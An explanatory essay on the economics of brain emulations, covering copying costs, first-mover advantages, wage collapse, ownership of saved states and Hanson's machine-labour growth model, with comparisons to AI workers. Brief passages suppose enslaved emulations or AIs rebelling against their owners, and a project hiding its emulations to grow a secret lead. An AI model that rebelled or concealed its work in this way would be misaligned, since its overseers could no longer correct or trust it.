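# Wealth Inequality and Political Control in an Economy of Copied Workers

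## What brain emulations are and why copying changes who holds wealth

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that models a particular person's brain closely enough to behave and work as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. If somebody did, a skilled worker could exist as a computer file, and whoever controlled the file and enough computers could run as many as a million copies of that worker. Since the 1990s, a small group of economists and philosophers has argued about who would have that control and how it would affect everyone else's income and political power.

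### How an emulation would work

The plan for emulating a brain is to copy it without understanding how it works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into three steps. First, a laboratory scans the brain, which with present methods means preserving it after death, slicing it very thinly and imaging every slice. Software then turns the images into an inventory of cells and connections. Finally, a computer simulates their activity over time, using a rule for how each small part responds to its neighbours, with a simulated or robotic body to supply senses and movement. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compares this with porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

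Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that details below some level can be ignored. For example, a simple rule for how a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) behaves could replace a model of its chemistry. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

An emulation also differs from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory, or report that there was none, because it reproduces the workings of the brain that produced the diary.

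An emulation doesn't have to reproduce everything about the original person to matter economically. Sandberg and Bostrom list several grades of success, and they separate the ability to perform all the tasks of some normally human job from having conscious experience and from being the same person as the original. An emulation that met only the job standard would still compete for the job, though whether it felt anything would matter a great deal for whether anyone could rightly own it.

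Four properties set such a worker apart from an ordinary one.

Copying matters most. Reading the state of one emulation and writing it into blank hardware produces two workers with the same memories and skills, who become less alike from then on. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a *clan*.

An em can also be stored as a snapshot, called a saved state, from which someone can start identical copies. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save one at least every five minutes of subjective time. A saved state serves both as a backup against accidents and as a template for making more workers. In Hanson's scenario, most work is done by short-lived copies that start fresh at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by the end of it.

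Copies need no childhood or schooling. Each human lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. With ems, someone trains one lawyer and starts the rest from its saved state, so training becomes a one-off expense, like writing a program.

Finally, ems can run at different speeds. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, for speeds up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human's. An em running at a thousand times human speed would cost about a thousand times as much per hour as one at human speed, but it would do a thousand hours of thinking in that hour, so the work would be finished sooner for about the same total cost.

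The em's *upkeep cost*, which is the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling that keep one emulation running, sets the price of the work. It is comparable to the cost of food and shelter for a human worker, and an em's wage can fall to this level but no lower.

### One brain each

Most people's main economic asset is their own ability to work. The owner of a profitable factory can use the profits to buy a second factory, then use the profits of both to buy a third, but a surgeon can't use her earnings to buy a second copy of her own skill. She can hire a colleague, but she has to pay the colleague a salary. She also can't store her skill, leave it to her heirs, or use it for more than 168 hours a week.

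Wages are very unequal, but each person has only their own labour to sell, so labour income is much more widely spread than it would be if people could accumulate labour as they do shares. Hanson argued in 1994 that even in an extremely rich society, most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work, as long as no machine could replace the brain.

Copying removes the limit on how much capacity for skilled work one party can own. The owner can pass that capacity to heirs and expand it out of its own profits, using the earnings of the first thousand copies to pay for the hardware of the next thousand. The ability to work, which is the most widely held form of wealth, can then be accumulated in the same way as the most concentrated form.

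### What there is to own

Ownership of an emulation has several parts, because the hardware, the saved state and the copy's earnings can each belong to someone different. As an invented example, suppose clients will pay $100,000 a year for the work of an emulated contract lawyer whose upkeep is $10,000, with computers priced at cost. Each copy then yields a surplus of $90,000 a year, and a hundred thousand copies yield $9 billion. This ignores, for now, that the fee would drop as copies multiplied. The ownership arrangements determine who gets the $9 billion.

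If computers are scarce and saved states of good lawyers are plentiful, the hardware owners get most of the surplus from the copies' work. Fifty firms, each with an equally good saved state, would bid against one another for machines until nearly all of the surplus went to rent.

In the opposite case, anyone can rent computers at cost, but only one file contains the best contract lawyer in the world. The money then goes to whoever holds that file, who might be the person originally scanned, the company that paid for the scan, a different company that later paid for the legal training, or a thief. In 1994, Hanson worried that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of illicit copies doing forced labour in hidden places. The rightful holder might never notice the theft, because they would still have the original.

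Who keeps a copy's earnings depends on its legal status. A copy with the legal standing of a free person could rent its own hardware, sell its services and keep what remained after paying its debts, including any loan that financed its creation. If the law treated the copy as property, its owner would keep all its earnings.

The same technology could produce very different distributions of wealth. If emulations owned themselves and rented cheap computers, income might be spread across an enormous number of copies. If a single company held the chips, the files and legal title to the emulations, it would collect the output of an entire labour force. A forecast about emulations and inequality is therefore uninformative unless it specifies who holds each of these.

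### Where the technology stands in 2026

In a 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson assumed the technology would exist and considered what would follow. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that deliberately set social consequences aside and focused on what an emulation would require. In his 2016 book, Hanson returned to the consequences at much greater length, assuming cheap emulations and using standard economics and engineering to work out their wages, cities and politics.

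Most of the workshop's participants thought a model would have to represent individual nerve cells firing, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to run such a model of a human brain in real time. The last column gives their 2008 forecasts of when $1 million would buy the processing power, and the range reflects two different trends in computer prices.

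| Detail in the model | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that fire, and their connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Plus electrical activity within each cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Plus the cell's small-molecule chemistry | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |

The bottom row requires ten million times as much processing as the top row. Nobody yet knows which row is right, so the upkeep cost, on which much of the economics depends, is uncertain by roughly the same factor.

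The main barrier to brain emulation is experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report. Computing power no longer holds the field back. Researchers have generally made more progress on smaller animals.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times, and their models reproduce a few of its behaviours. But as of late 2025, the best recordings captured only about half of its neurons at once.

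Emulation has since advanced furthest in fruit flies. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete wiring of an adult male's brain and nerve cord, which contain more than 166,000 neurons. Six months earlier, Eon Systems had connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), separately trained controllers do the walking, and the team chose by hand how the firing of a few neurons steers them. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The lack of learning matters most for the labour market, because a worker who can't learn on the job is worth little to an employer.

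Detailed maps of mammal brains still cover only tiny volumes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed reconstruction of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction covers about the same volume, which is less than a millionth of the brain, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells had been fully checked in the first release.

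The large brain simulations that have made headlines do not contain anyone's memories or professional skills. A team using the Fugaku supercomputer has simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, as reported in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, but it filled in the model from general databases of cell types and connections. Another group has simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on about 14,000 graphics processors, at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. That group worked from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny objects that simulating something the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain.

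The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 also belongs with the diary model, though it may predict brain activity well. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that researchers will train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging blurs together the activity of vast numbers of neurons.

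A human emulation would start with a map of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one would take 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel for a decade, and put the raw images at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The short summary projects a cost near $1 per neuron by 2030, and so budgets around $100 billion for a human map.

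These figures are uncertain. The same summary gives $1 billion for a mouse map, whereas Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the longer report's authors, describes a possible route to one for $100 million in about five years. A 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost of human checking of the mouse map alone at $7–21 billion. Much of the difference comes from AI that traces neurons, so the forecasts depend on how fast AI improves.

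A map of a brain's structure would still not show how each cell behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be feasible, so researchers would have to infer behaviour from structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. The Asimov Press essay and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both predict a human emulation within a few decades. That seems a reasonable guess from people close to the work, but it assumes that behaviour can be reliably inferred from structure.

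### Emulations and AI workers

Hanson considered in 1994 what would happen if brain emulations came before human-level AI, and in his 2016 book he still expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Human-level AI now looks likely to come first, since AI systems already do paid skilled work, while researchers have emulated only part of a fly's brain.

This is why economists have begun to ask the same questions about AI workers that they used to ask about emulations. A trained AI model is a kind of saved state. Its developer pays to train it once and can then run as many copies as the available chips allow, each with upkeep costs for hardware and power. Any argument that relies only on cheap copying and upkeep costs should apply to both emulations and AI models.

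Arguments about the workers themselves don't transfer so easily. An emulation is a copy of a person, with that person's wants, friendships and grudges, and Hanson expects that engineers could make only limited tweaks to these. It may refuse a job or claim to own itself, and the person who was scanned may also have a claim. In the 1994 essay, an upload agrees to a new copy only if she expects the copy's income to make its life worth living, so her preferences set the lowest income at which she will copy herself. The owner of an AI system only needs to cover its upkeep.

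Hanson contrasted loyal human-level AIs with uploads. Having such AIs, he wrote, would be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working. Uploads would be people one could trade with, lend to and share a legal system with. Treating them as property might be "especially unwise", because segregated and enslaved groups tend to rebel. In a footnote, he extends the warning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Whether AI systems have wants in the relevant sense is disputed, but it's hard to see how an emulation that behaves like the original person could lack them.

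## Who would own the first emulations and how long their lead would last

The first working emulation of a lawyer would be very expensive to develop, but each further copy would cost only its hardware and power. Drugs are similar, since a new one takes years to develop but each additional pill costs pennies to make. In such industries, it's hard to compete with a firm that has already paid for development.

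### One large cost and many small ones

Call the one-time cost of scanning, debugging and training an emulation *F*, and the yearly upkeep of each copy *c*. As an invented example, let F be $20 billion and c be $10,000, and suppose clients want a million copies of a contract lawyer. A newcomer's investors want a 10% return, which is $2 billion a year on top of upkeep. Even if the newcomer wins every client, it must charge each of them at least

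c + (10% × F) / 1,000,000 = $12,000 a year.

An incumbent that has already recovered its F can profit at any fee above $10,000. At $10,500, it makes $500 million a year. Even if a newcomer matched this fee and took the whole market, it would earn only 2.5% a year on its $20 billion.

The incumbent doesn't have to charge so little until a rival appears. It could keep its fee at $50,000, as long as potential rivals expect it to cut the fee when one of them enters. The threat of a cut is credible even if the incumbent hasn't recovered its F, because F is already spent and any fee above upkeep is better than losing the client.

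The barrier weakens as the market grows, so small occupations would be the hardest to enter. If the same F is spread over a hundred million copies, it adds only $20 a year to the fee each copy must earn, and a newcomer whose lawyer was 1% more productive could enter the market.

In 1994, Hanson expected that sellers would charge well above the cost of a copy to recoup training costs, and that some clans would restrict copying to keep prices up.

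Estimates of F are very uncertain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extrapolated from electron microscopy and estimated that mapping a single human brain would cost $20–59 trillion. Two years later, the Asimov Press essay put the cost at about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, because the first project would pay for the microscopes. F would therefore be smaller for a latecomer than for the pioneer, but still far more than most people could afford.

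### Copies of the first few dozen people

Hanson applied this reasoning to the whole labour market. He wrote that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the labour niches. For this to happen, either creating an upload from a brain must cost far more than copying one, or hardware must be so cheap that even the earliest uploads run very fast.

Speed matters because a faster emulation gains experience sooner. At a thousand times human speed, it gets a year of practice in under nine hours. Someone scanned a year later would face a rival with a thousand years of practice, whose work clients already knew.

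Early clans could also move beyond their original trades. Their copies could borrow money to retrain if the wage in another trade more than covered the cost of learning it.

The 1994 essay also gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, so extra speed is worth little while the co-workers are human. Minds might also wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. A million workers who think alike would be at a disadvantage in creative trades, though their uniformity might help them build a reputation in contract law.

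Very fast early emulations also look unlikely on current hardware. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Adding more processors doesn't solve either problem. High scanning costs would more plausibly lead to Hanson's result than very fast emulations would.

### Whether delay makes things worse

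Hanson concluded that delaying emulation would make the outcome less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politics delayed uploading, so copies would be cheaper and faster when the first emulation arrived.

The Asimov Press essay estimates that even a very simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors. If each rents for $2 an hour (an assumed round figure), one emulation would cost roughly $350 million a year to run. A $20 billion scan would then cost as much as running a single copy for about 57 years, and copies would be too expensive to fill the labour market. If hardware became 10,000 times cheaper while the cost of scanning stayed the same, running a copy would cost about $35,000 a year, and the scan would cost as much as running 570,000 copies for a year. The fixed cost of the scan would then be by far the larger obstacle for a newcomer.

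Hanson's claim therefore requires c to fall faster than F during the delay. If scanning became cheaper at the same rate as computing, the ratio between their costs wouldn't change.

The long-term trend in costs supports Hanson. Since the first map of a worm's nervous system in 1986, the cost of mapping a neuron has halved roughly every five years, while the cost of computing has fallen much faster. Recent forecasts point the other way, because the estimated cost of mapping a human brain fell at least 200-fold between 2024 and 2026. But those estimates assume different methods, and nobody has mapped a human brain at either price.

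The result also depends on which activities the delay stops. A ban on running human emulations would not stop neuroscientists from mapping mouse brains, and their tools would keep making a human scan cheaper. The argument works best for a delay that halts brain scanning.

In Overcoming Bias' *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on his blog, Hanson asks which of three technologies will be ready last:

- If computing is last, the first emulations are expensive and take over jobs slowly as costs fall. Many firms make computers, so access is less likely to be very unequal.
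- If scanning is last, there may be billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. Most niches could be full before anyone scans a second person, or a hundredth.
- If the modelling of cells is last, a sudden insight could set off the transition without warning. Hanson expects large inequality in both economic and military power.

Computing isn't the main obstacle for researchers today, but a laboratory can tolerate running costs that an employer can't. Cutting the cost from $350 million a year to $35,000 takes about 13 halvings. If it halves every two to three years, it will reach $35,000 between about 2053 and 2066. The Asimov Press essay guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s, and allows for an error of 20 to 50 years.

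On these numbers, computing would be ready last, which is the least disruptive of Hanson's cases. If scanning or cell modelling were delayed by 20 years or more, the order could reverse. So Hanson is probably right that delaying brain science would risk more inequality, but delaying cheaper chips would reduce that risk.

### Who could pay for the first one

In a mailing-list post, *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) argued that firms would pay for most of the first uploads. He assumed that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a person while human labour was still valuable, and well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Corporate uploads would then have a head start in filling the available niches.

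Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, disputed the timing. In *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Bradbury (2000) expected most people to prefer a gradual, non-destructive form of uploading, and thought it would arrive so soon after the destructive kind that firms couldn't justify the risk of investing. He also doubted that copies would be so useful, since a firm with 3,000 copies of a scriptwriter might be 3,000 directors short. He had said in an earlier message that investors might balk when they realised that copies could make the investors' own education obsolete.

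Hanson replied that individuals would catch up with firms only if costs collapsed overnight, say from $100 billion for a destructive upload to $1,000 for a safe one. If costs fell gradually, firms could afford uploads first. Hanson didn't expect public resistance to hold when a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500.

Hanson has the stronger argument here, because a price that starts in the tens of billions and falls slowly will be affordable to firms long before it is affordable to households. His assumption that human labour will still be valuable is weaker. If AI systems already do most skilled work cheaply, the first emulated lawyer will make much less money for its owner. Another reply in the thread pointed out that if the law gave uploads human rights, they would also be much less profitable for firms.

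A volunteer who paid for their own scan would have the clearest claim to the resulting emulation, but only a few of the richest people in the world could afford it. Everyone else would need backers, who would want a share of the earnings.

Volunteers would still have some bargaining power. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that the first scans will destroy the brain, so developers must either find people who expect their copies to be treated well or kill people against their will. He was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks humans will choose which brains to copy based on self-interest. How much a volunteer could demand would depend on how many others were willing, since a firm with many capable candidates could take whoever asked for least.

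Some of the first people scanned might be unable to bargain. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many might be cryonics patients, whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of later revival. According to the Asimov Press essay, the first models will probably combine data from many brains and so won't resemble any particular person. A developer could then claim the whole emulation with no original person to contest it, though the developer would presumably have to pay for the emulation's education.

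Firms can raise more money and are used to taking such risks. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, Hanson predicted that no investor would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1% chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. The economist James Miller added that some firms and rich individuals would build an emulation at a loss, for the prestige. They could also rent computers at off-peak times, so that $300 million might buy a thousand hours on $3 billion of hardware.

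A state might not need to make the first scan, because it could seize the technology from whoever did. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI who took part in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a firm with this technology in private hands. Miller expected governments to spend trillions once cheap emulations were clearly coming. In the 2000 thread, someone asked whether the US Defense Department would have uploads before companies did. Bradbury answered that phone makers had replaced the military as the main drivers of small, fast computers, and that the department could benefit from their progress.

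So a firm is the most likely first developer, but that firm might not stay in control for long.

### How long a lead would last

Hanson thought the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because news of a success would draw enormous investment and there are a limited number of ways to emulate a brain. The first team to produce a working emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply.

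A rival that has already paid its own fixed cost, F, when the leader starts selling can also price near upkeep. The fixed cost would therefore protect early developers from anyone who started later, but it would do little to protect the leader from the other early developers.

Shulman argued that the lead could instead grow, because emulated engineers can work on better emulations. In his model, the rate of research equals the amount of hardware the project has times the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. That number rises as research accumulates. If it rises in proportion to the total research done so far, research grows exponentially, and ten times as much hardware makes the growth rate ten times higher. A government could supply that hardware by giving the project the country's server farms.

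Hanson objected that the leader's in-house emulated engineers aren't really cheap, because the leader gives up the fees they could have earned from clients. Miller similarly argued that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that lenders would first have to trust the courts to enforce repayment.

Hanson's objection is sound if anyone can rent the leader's emulations, but much weaker if the leader keeps them secret, because rivals then can't hire them. Hanson expected the revenue from selling to be irresistible, but Shulman pointed out that a secretive project could earn money by selling books, music and games without saying who made them. The project would still need emulations that cost less than human engineers. If computing is the last technology to be ready, that cost advantage will arrive gradually, and rivals will have time to catch up.

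Hanson's other evidence for short leads is historical. Overcoming Bias' *History of Transition Inequality* compares how much early movers gained from successive jumps in growth rates. Everyone alive descends from a few groups of early humans, who at times numbered at most a few thousand. When farming spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population, because locals learned to farm too. Western Europeans, who industrialised first, were about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimates that their descendants' share has grown by a factor of less than 2.5.

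In *Outside View of Singularity*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests three reasons for the trend, but none of them fully applies to workers who can be copied.

Hanson argues that economies now double in fewer generations, so a lineage with a head start has fewer generations in which to multiply before others catch up. He concedes that this depends on how long a generation lasts. An emulation can produce an adult copy as soon as a machine is free, and a clan could take over existing machines without waiting for the economy to grow.

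The second reason is that people have become better at sharing information, so others can adopt a new method without being displaced by its inventors. Leaks would help rival firms build emulations but would do much less for rival workers, because a stolen file of the best lawyer only produces more copies of that lawyer. A commenter on the post noted that AI code on a private server is far harder to reverse-engineer than a plough or a steam engine, and the same would apply to emulations.

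Trading partners share in each other's gains. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Early emulation firms would need chips, power and land, so the owners of these should do well. The firms would have much less need for people who had only their labour to sell.

The historical figures also mostly count descendants, but income and wealth are better measures for questions of ownership, and Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in income. A later post on Overcoming Bias says that inequality among cities, nations and firms within each era has risen, while the rewards for moving first have shrunk. This history gives some reason to expect any one firm's lead to be short, but little reassurance for workers who arrive after the first clans.

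### Who owns a leading AI developer in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an example of who can own a company that needs enormous sums before it can sell copies cheaply. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, an analysis of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, reports that Amazon would own about 14.7% of Anthropic after the offering and Alphabet about 13.7%. No other outside investor is listed with 5% or more.

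Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders would keep about 3.2% of the main class of shares. At the top of the price range, their combined holdings would be worth about $130 billion, or roughly 9% of the company.

Control is much more concentrated. According to Financial Express, a single special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust, intended to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares of another class carry no votes.

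The offering and a linked private placement would raise up to $90.4 billion, close to what Asimov Press estimates the first map of a human brain would cost. A firm could plausibly finance an emulation the same way. Its founders would have to give outside investors most of the profits but could still keep control of the copies.

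## How wages fall and where the income goes as copies multiply

An early developer can charge far more for its copies' work than they cost to run, as long as nobody undercuts it. Once several clans compete, or emulations can choose whether to copy themselves, the price of that work starts to fall. How far it falls depends on when another copy stops being worth making.

### The copying rule

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care either way about having copies. A lender offers to pay for the hardware to run one. The copy would start with no possessions, but it could earn a lawyer's wage and repay the loan from it, so neither the lawyer nor the copy needs savings. The lawyer should agree if the wage would cover the copy's upkeep and loan payments and still leave it a life worth living.

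If a lawyer finds it worthwhile to make one copy of herself, a second is probably worthwhile too. She keeps making copies until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. She would make more copies if she enjoyed their company and fewer if she resented the competition.

Hanson argues that wages would fall even if only a few emulations were willing to copy themselves, provided there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Pay would drop to near the lowest wage any of them would accept. For example, lawyers who held out for more would lose their jobs, even though there would be more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of one person.

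The lowest wage anyone will accept should also fall over time. Lenders would prefer to fund copies of capable people with modest demands, since those copies are the most likely to repay, and each round of copying would make such people a larger share of the population. Hanson still doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Training and rest that raise later earnings pay for themselves, so competition would eliminate only unproductive spending.

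In his book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to the scanned minds. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he breaks the wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job.

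Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear as well. In a passage that Econlib reprints from the book, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulations can be just as plentiful as any others. If lawyers and janitors cost about the same, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

### A worked example

Suppose that N working copies produce a total output of 200 × √N. Employers compete for copies, so each copy earns a wage equal to what one more copy would add to output, which is 100 / √N. The rest of the output goes to the owners of the other inputs, such as land and factories, which are fixed in amount. Each copy costs 1 to maintain.

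With a single worker, output is 200. The worker earns 100 and the other owners get 100. A second copy would lower the wage to 71 but cost only 1 to run, so somebody will make it. At 100 copies, the wage is 10. Copying stops being profitable at 10,000 copies, when the wage has fallen to 1, the cost of running a copy. Output is then 20,000. The other owners get 10,000, and the workers earn 10,000, all of which goes to upkeep.

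A single owner of the saved state would stop copying much earlier. The owner's profit is the number of copies times the gap between wage and upkeep, or 100√N − N, which is highest at 2,500 copies. Each copy then earns 2, and the owner makes a profit of 2,500.

| Arrangement | Copies | Wage | Total upkeep | Surplus above upkeep | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1 | 100 | 1 | 99, to the worker | 100 |
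| Free copying, hardware at cost | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| One owner of the saved state limits copies | 2,500 | 2 | 2,500 | 2,500, to that owner | 5,000 |
| Free copying, but only 2,500 machines | 2,500 | 2 | 2,500 | 2,500, to the hardware owners | 5,000 |

The last two rows have the same wage and the same number of workers, but different people get the surplus. When machines are scarce, their owners collect it as rent. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects people to make more copies until the rising price of computing meets the falling wage.

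If one party owned the saved state and all the other assets, it would have no reason to limit copies. It would run 10,000 copies and keep the 10,000 in income left after upkeep. Limiting copies to 2,500 would earn it 2,500 more from the saved state but 5,000 less from the other assets, a net loss of 2,500.

These numbers depend on how little the least demanding emulation will accept. If no emulation would work for less than 4, the top of Hanson's range, copying would stop at 625 copies and each would earn 3 more than its upkeep. The square root is also a convenient assumption. If clients wanted many more lawyers as soon as the fee dropped, the wage would fall more slowly and copying would go further.

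In the free-copying case, half of all output goes to running the workers. When a commenter on Caplan's Econlib review of the book asked what emulations would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means goods such as computers, energy and cooling. Total output therefore overstates how much is left for anyone to enjoy. In the example, total output rises 100-fold, but output after upkeep rises only about 50-fold.

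### Keeping copies scarce

A limit on copies is hard to maintain. When the wage is 2 and upkeep is 1, any member of the clan could secretly start another copy and keep the difference, while the other members would bear almost all of the resulting loss in wages.

The clans that Hanson expected to restrict copying might therefore make the decision centrally, so that no member could make more copies on its own, or rely on informal pressure. His later post *Boost For Being Best* argues that nearly all clans would coordinate like this, because a clan that couldn't agree on its wages would never recover what it spent on training and marketing, and would go out of business.

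Software companies use copyright to stop other people from copying their products. Shulman doubts that this would work well for emulations. Labour would be a much larger part of a firm's costs than any program is today, so firms would be more tempted to use pirated workers than to pirate any earlier software. But a group of copies with the same stable aims could choose not to make too many copies. It would collect the full profit without needing a court to punish anyone, and it could spend the money on developing better workers.

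But loyalty doesn't protect a clan from competition with other clans. According to *Boost For Being Best*, under the most severe competition the best clan can earn more than the ordinary wage only by the percentage that its productivity exceeds the second best's. Using the spread of human wages and a pool of 10 billion people, Hanson estimates that the best person at a task is a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up. In the worked example, a clan with a 3% lead could fill every job, but its profit would be about 290 instead of 2,500. Hanson thinks 3% is probably an underestimate, and that the top few clans could coordinate somewhat.

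So limiting copies is most profitable early on, when developers have scanned very few people, or if the leading clans collude. Once there are many good substitutes, most of the gains go to the owners of whatever else is scarce.

### Hanson's growth model

The worked example leaves out growth, so it can't show why machines have mostly raised wages until now. Hanson offers an explanation in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His model applies to any machine that can replace a human worker, and he gives uploads as one way to build one.

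Output, Y, depends on the general level of technology A, on labour L, on ordinary computers M, and on all other capital K, which includes education:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines that can replace humans. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. People can either consume what the economy produces or use it to make more capital:

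Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

Here C is consumption, P is the price of a computer, and the primes mark yearly additions to each stock.

Investors buy a computer only if its yearly earnings cover the interest on the purchase price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. If the purchase price is P, the interest rate is I, and computer prices fall at a yearly rate d, each computer must earn P × (I + d) a year.

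As long as computers are expensive, a machine that could do a person's job would cost more than it earned, so nobody builds one and U is zero. The human wage is then α × Y / H, so it rises with output per person. Ordinary computers help raise it by making human work more productive.

Once computers are cheap enough, investors start buying machine workers, and they continue until both uses of a computer earn the same. A human who does the same work can't charge more than the machine costs, so the human wage is also P × (I + d). From then on, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

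The same formula gives the steady growth rate in both phases:

growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, which makes d about 35%. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. In the second phase, machines take over labour's part in production, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

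After ten years at these rates, output would be about 90 times larger and the wage about one thirty-second of its starting level. The number of machine workers would more than double every year. Average human income could still rise very quickly if humans kept a constant share of the capital, including a claim on what the machine workers earn.

In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable, so human wages keep rising until machines do most jobs. The change could still be fast. In an example from Hanson, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

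Wages needn't collapse if people insist that humans provide some services. Hanson considers a case where such work earns 5% of output, compared with 25% for all human labour before. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it. At that rate, the average wage would take five or six years to return to its old level. This exception is important because it depends only on what rich people want to buy.

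The model's predictions of how fast a real economy would grow are much less reliable than its predictions of the direction of wages, because they change greatly with a small change in human labour's share. When Hanson lets technology improve with production experience, cutting that share from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, the model has no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates forever.

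The first phase fits the historical record quite well. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also found that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But in their model, the labour share that maximises wages depends on capital per worker. Mass copying would add workers much faster than factories or roads, so we can infer little about the second phase from these estimates.

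### Whether wages collapse or only stop growing

Restrepo (2025) agrees with Hanson about what sets the wage but not about how low it falls. *We Won't be Missed* models an economy in which computers can do all work, given enough computing power. In the model's long run, a person earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed but would then stop rising while output kept growing.

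In Restrepo's model, each unit of computing power stays equally valuable as more are added, because computers can expand every kind of work that growth requires. In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper and returns diminish as inputs grow. Real economies need land and energy, whose supply can't grow indefinitely, so Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns seems more realistic over long periods.

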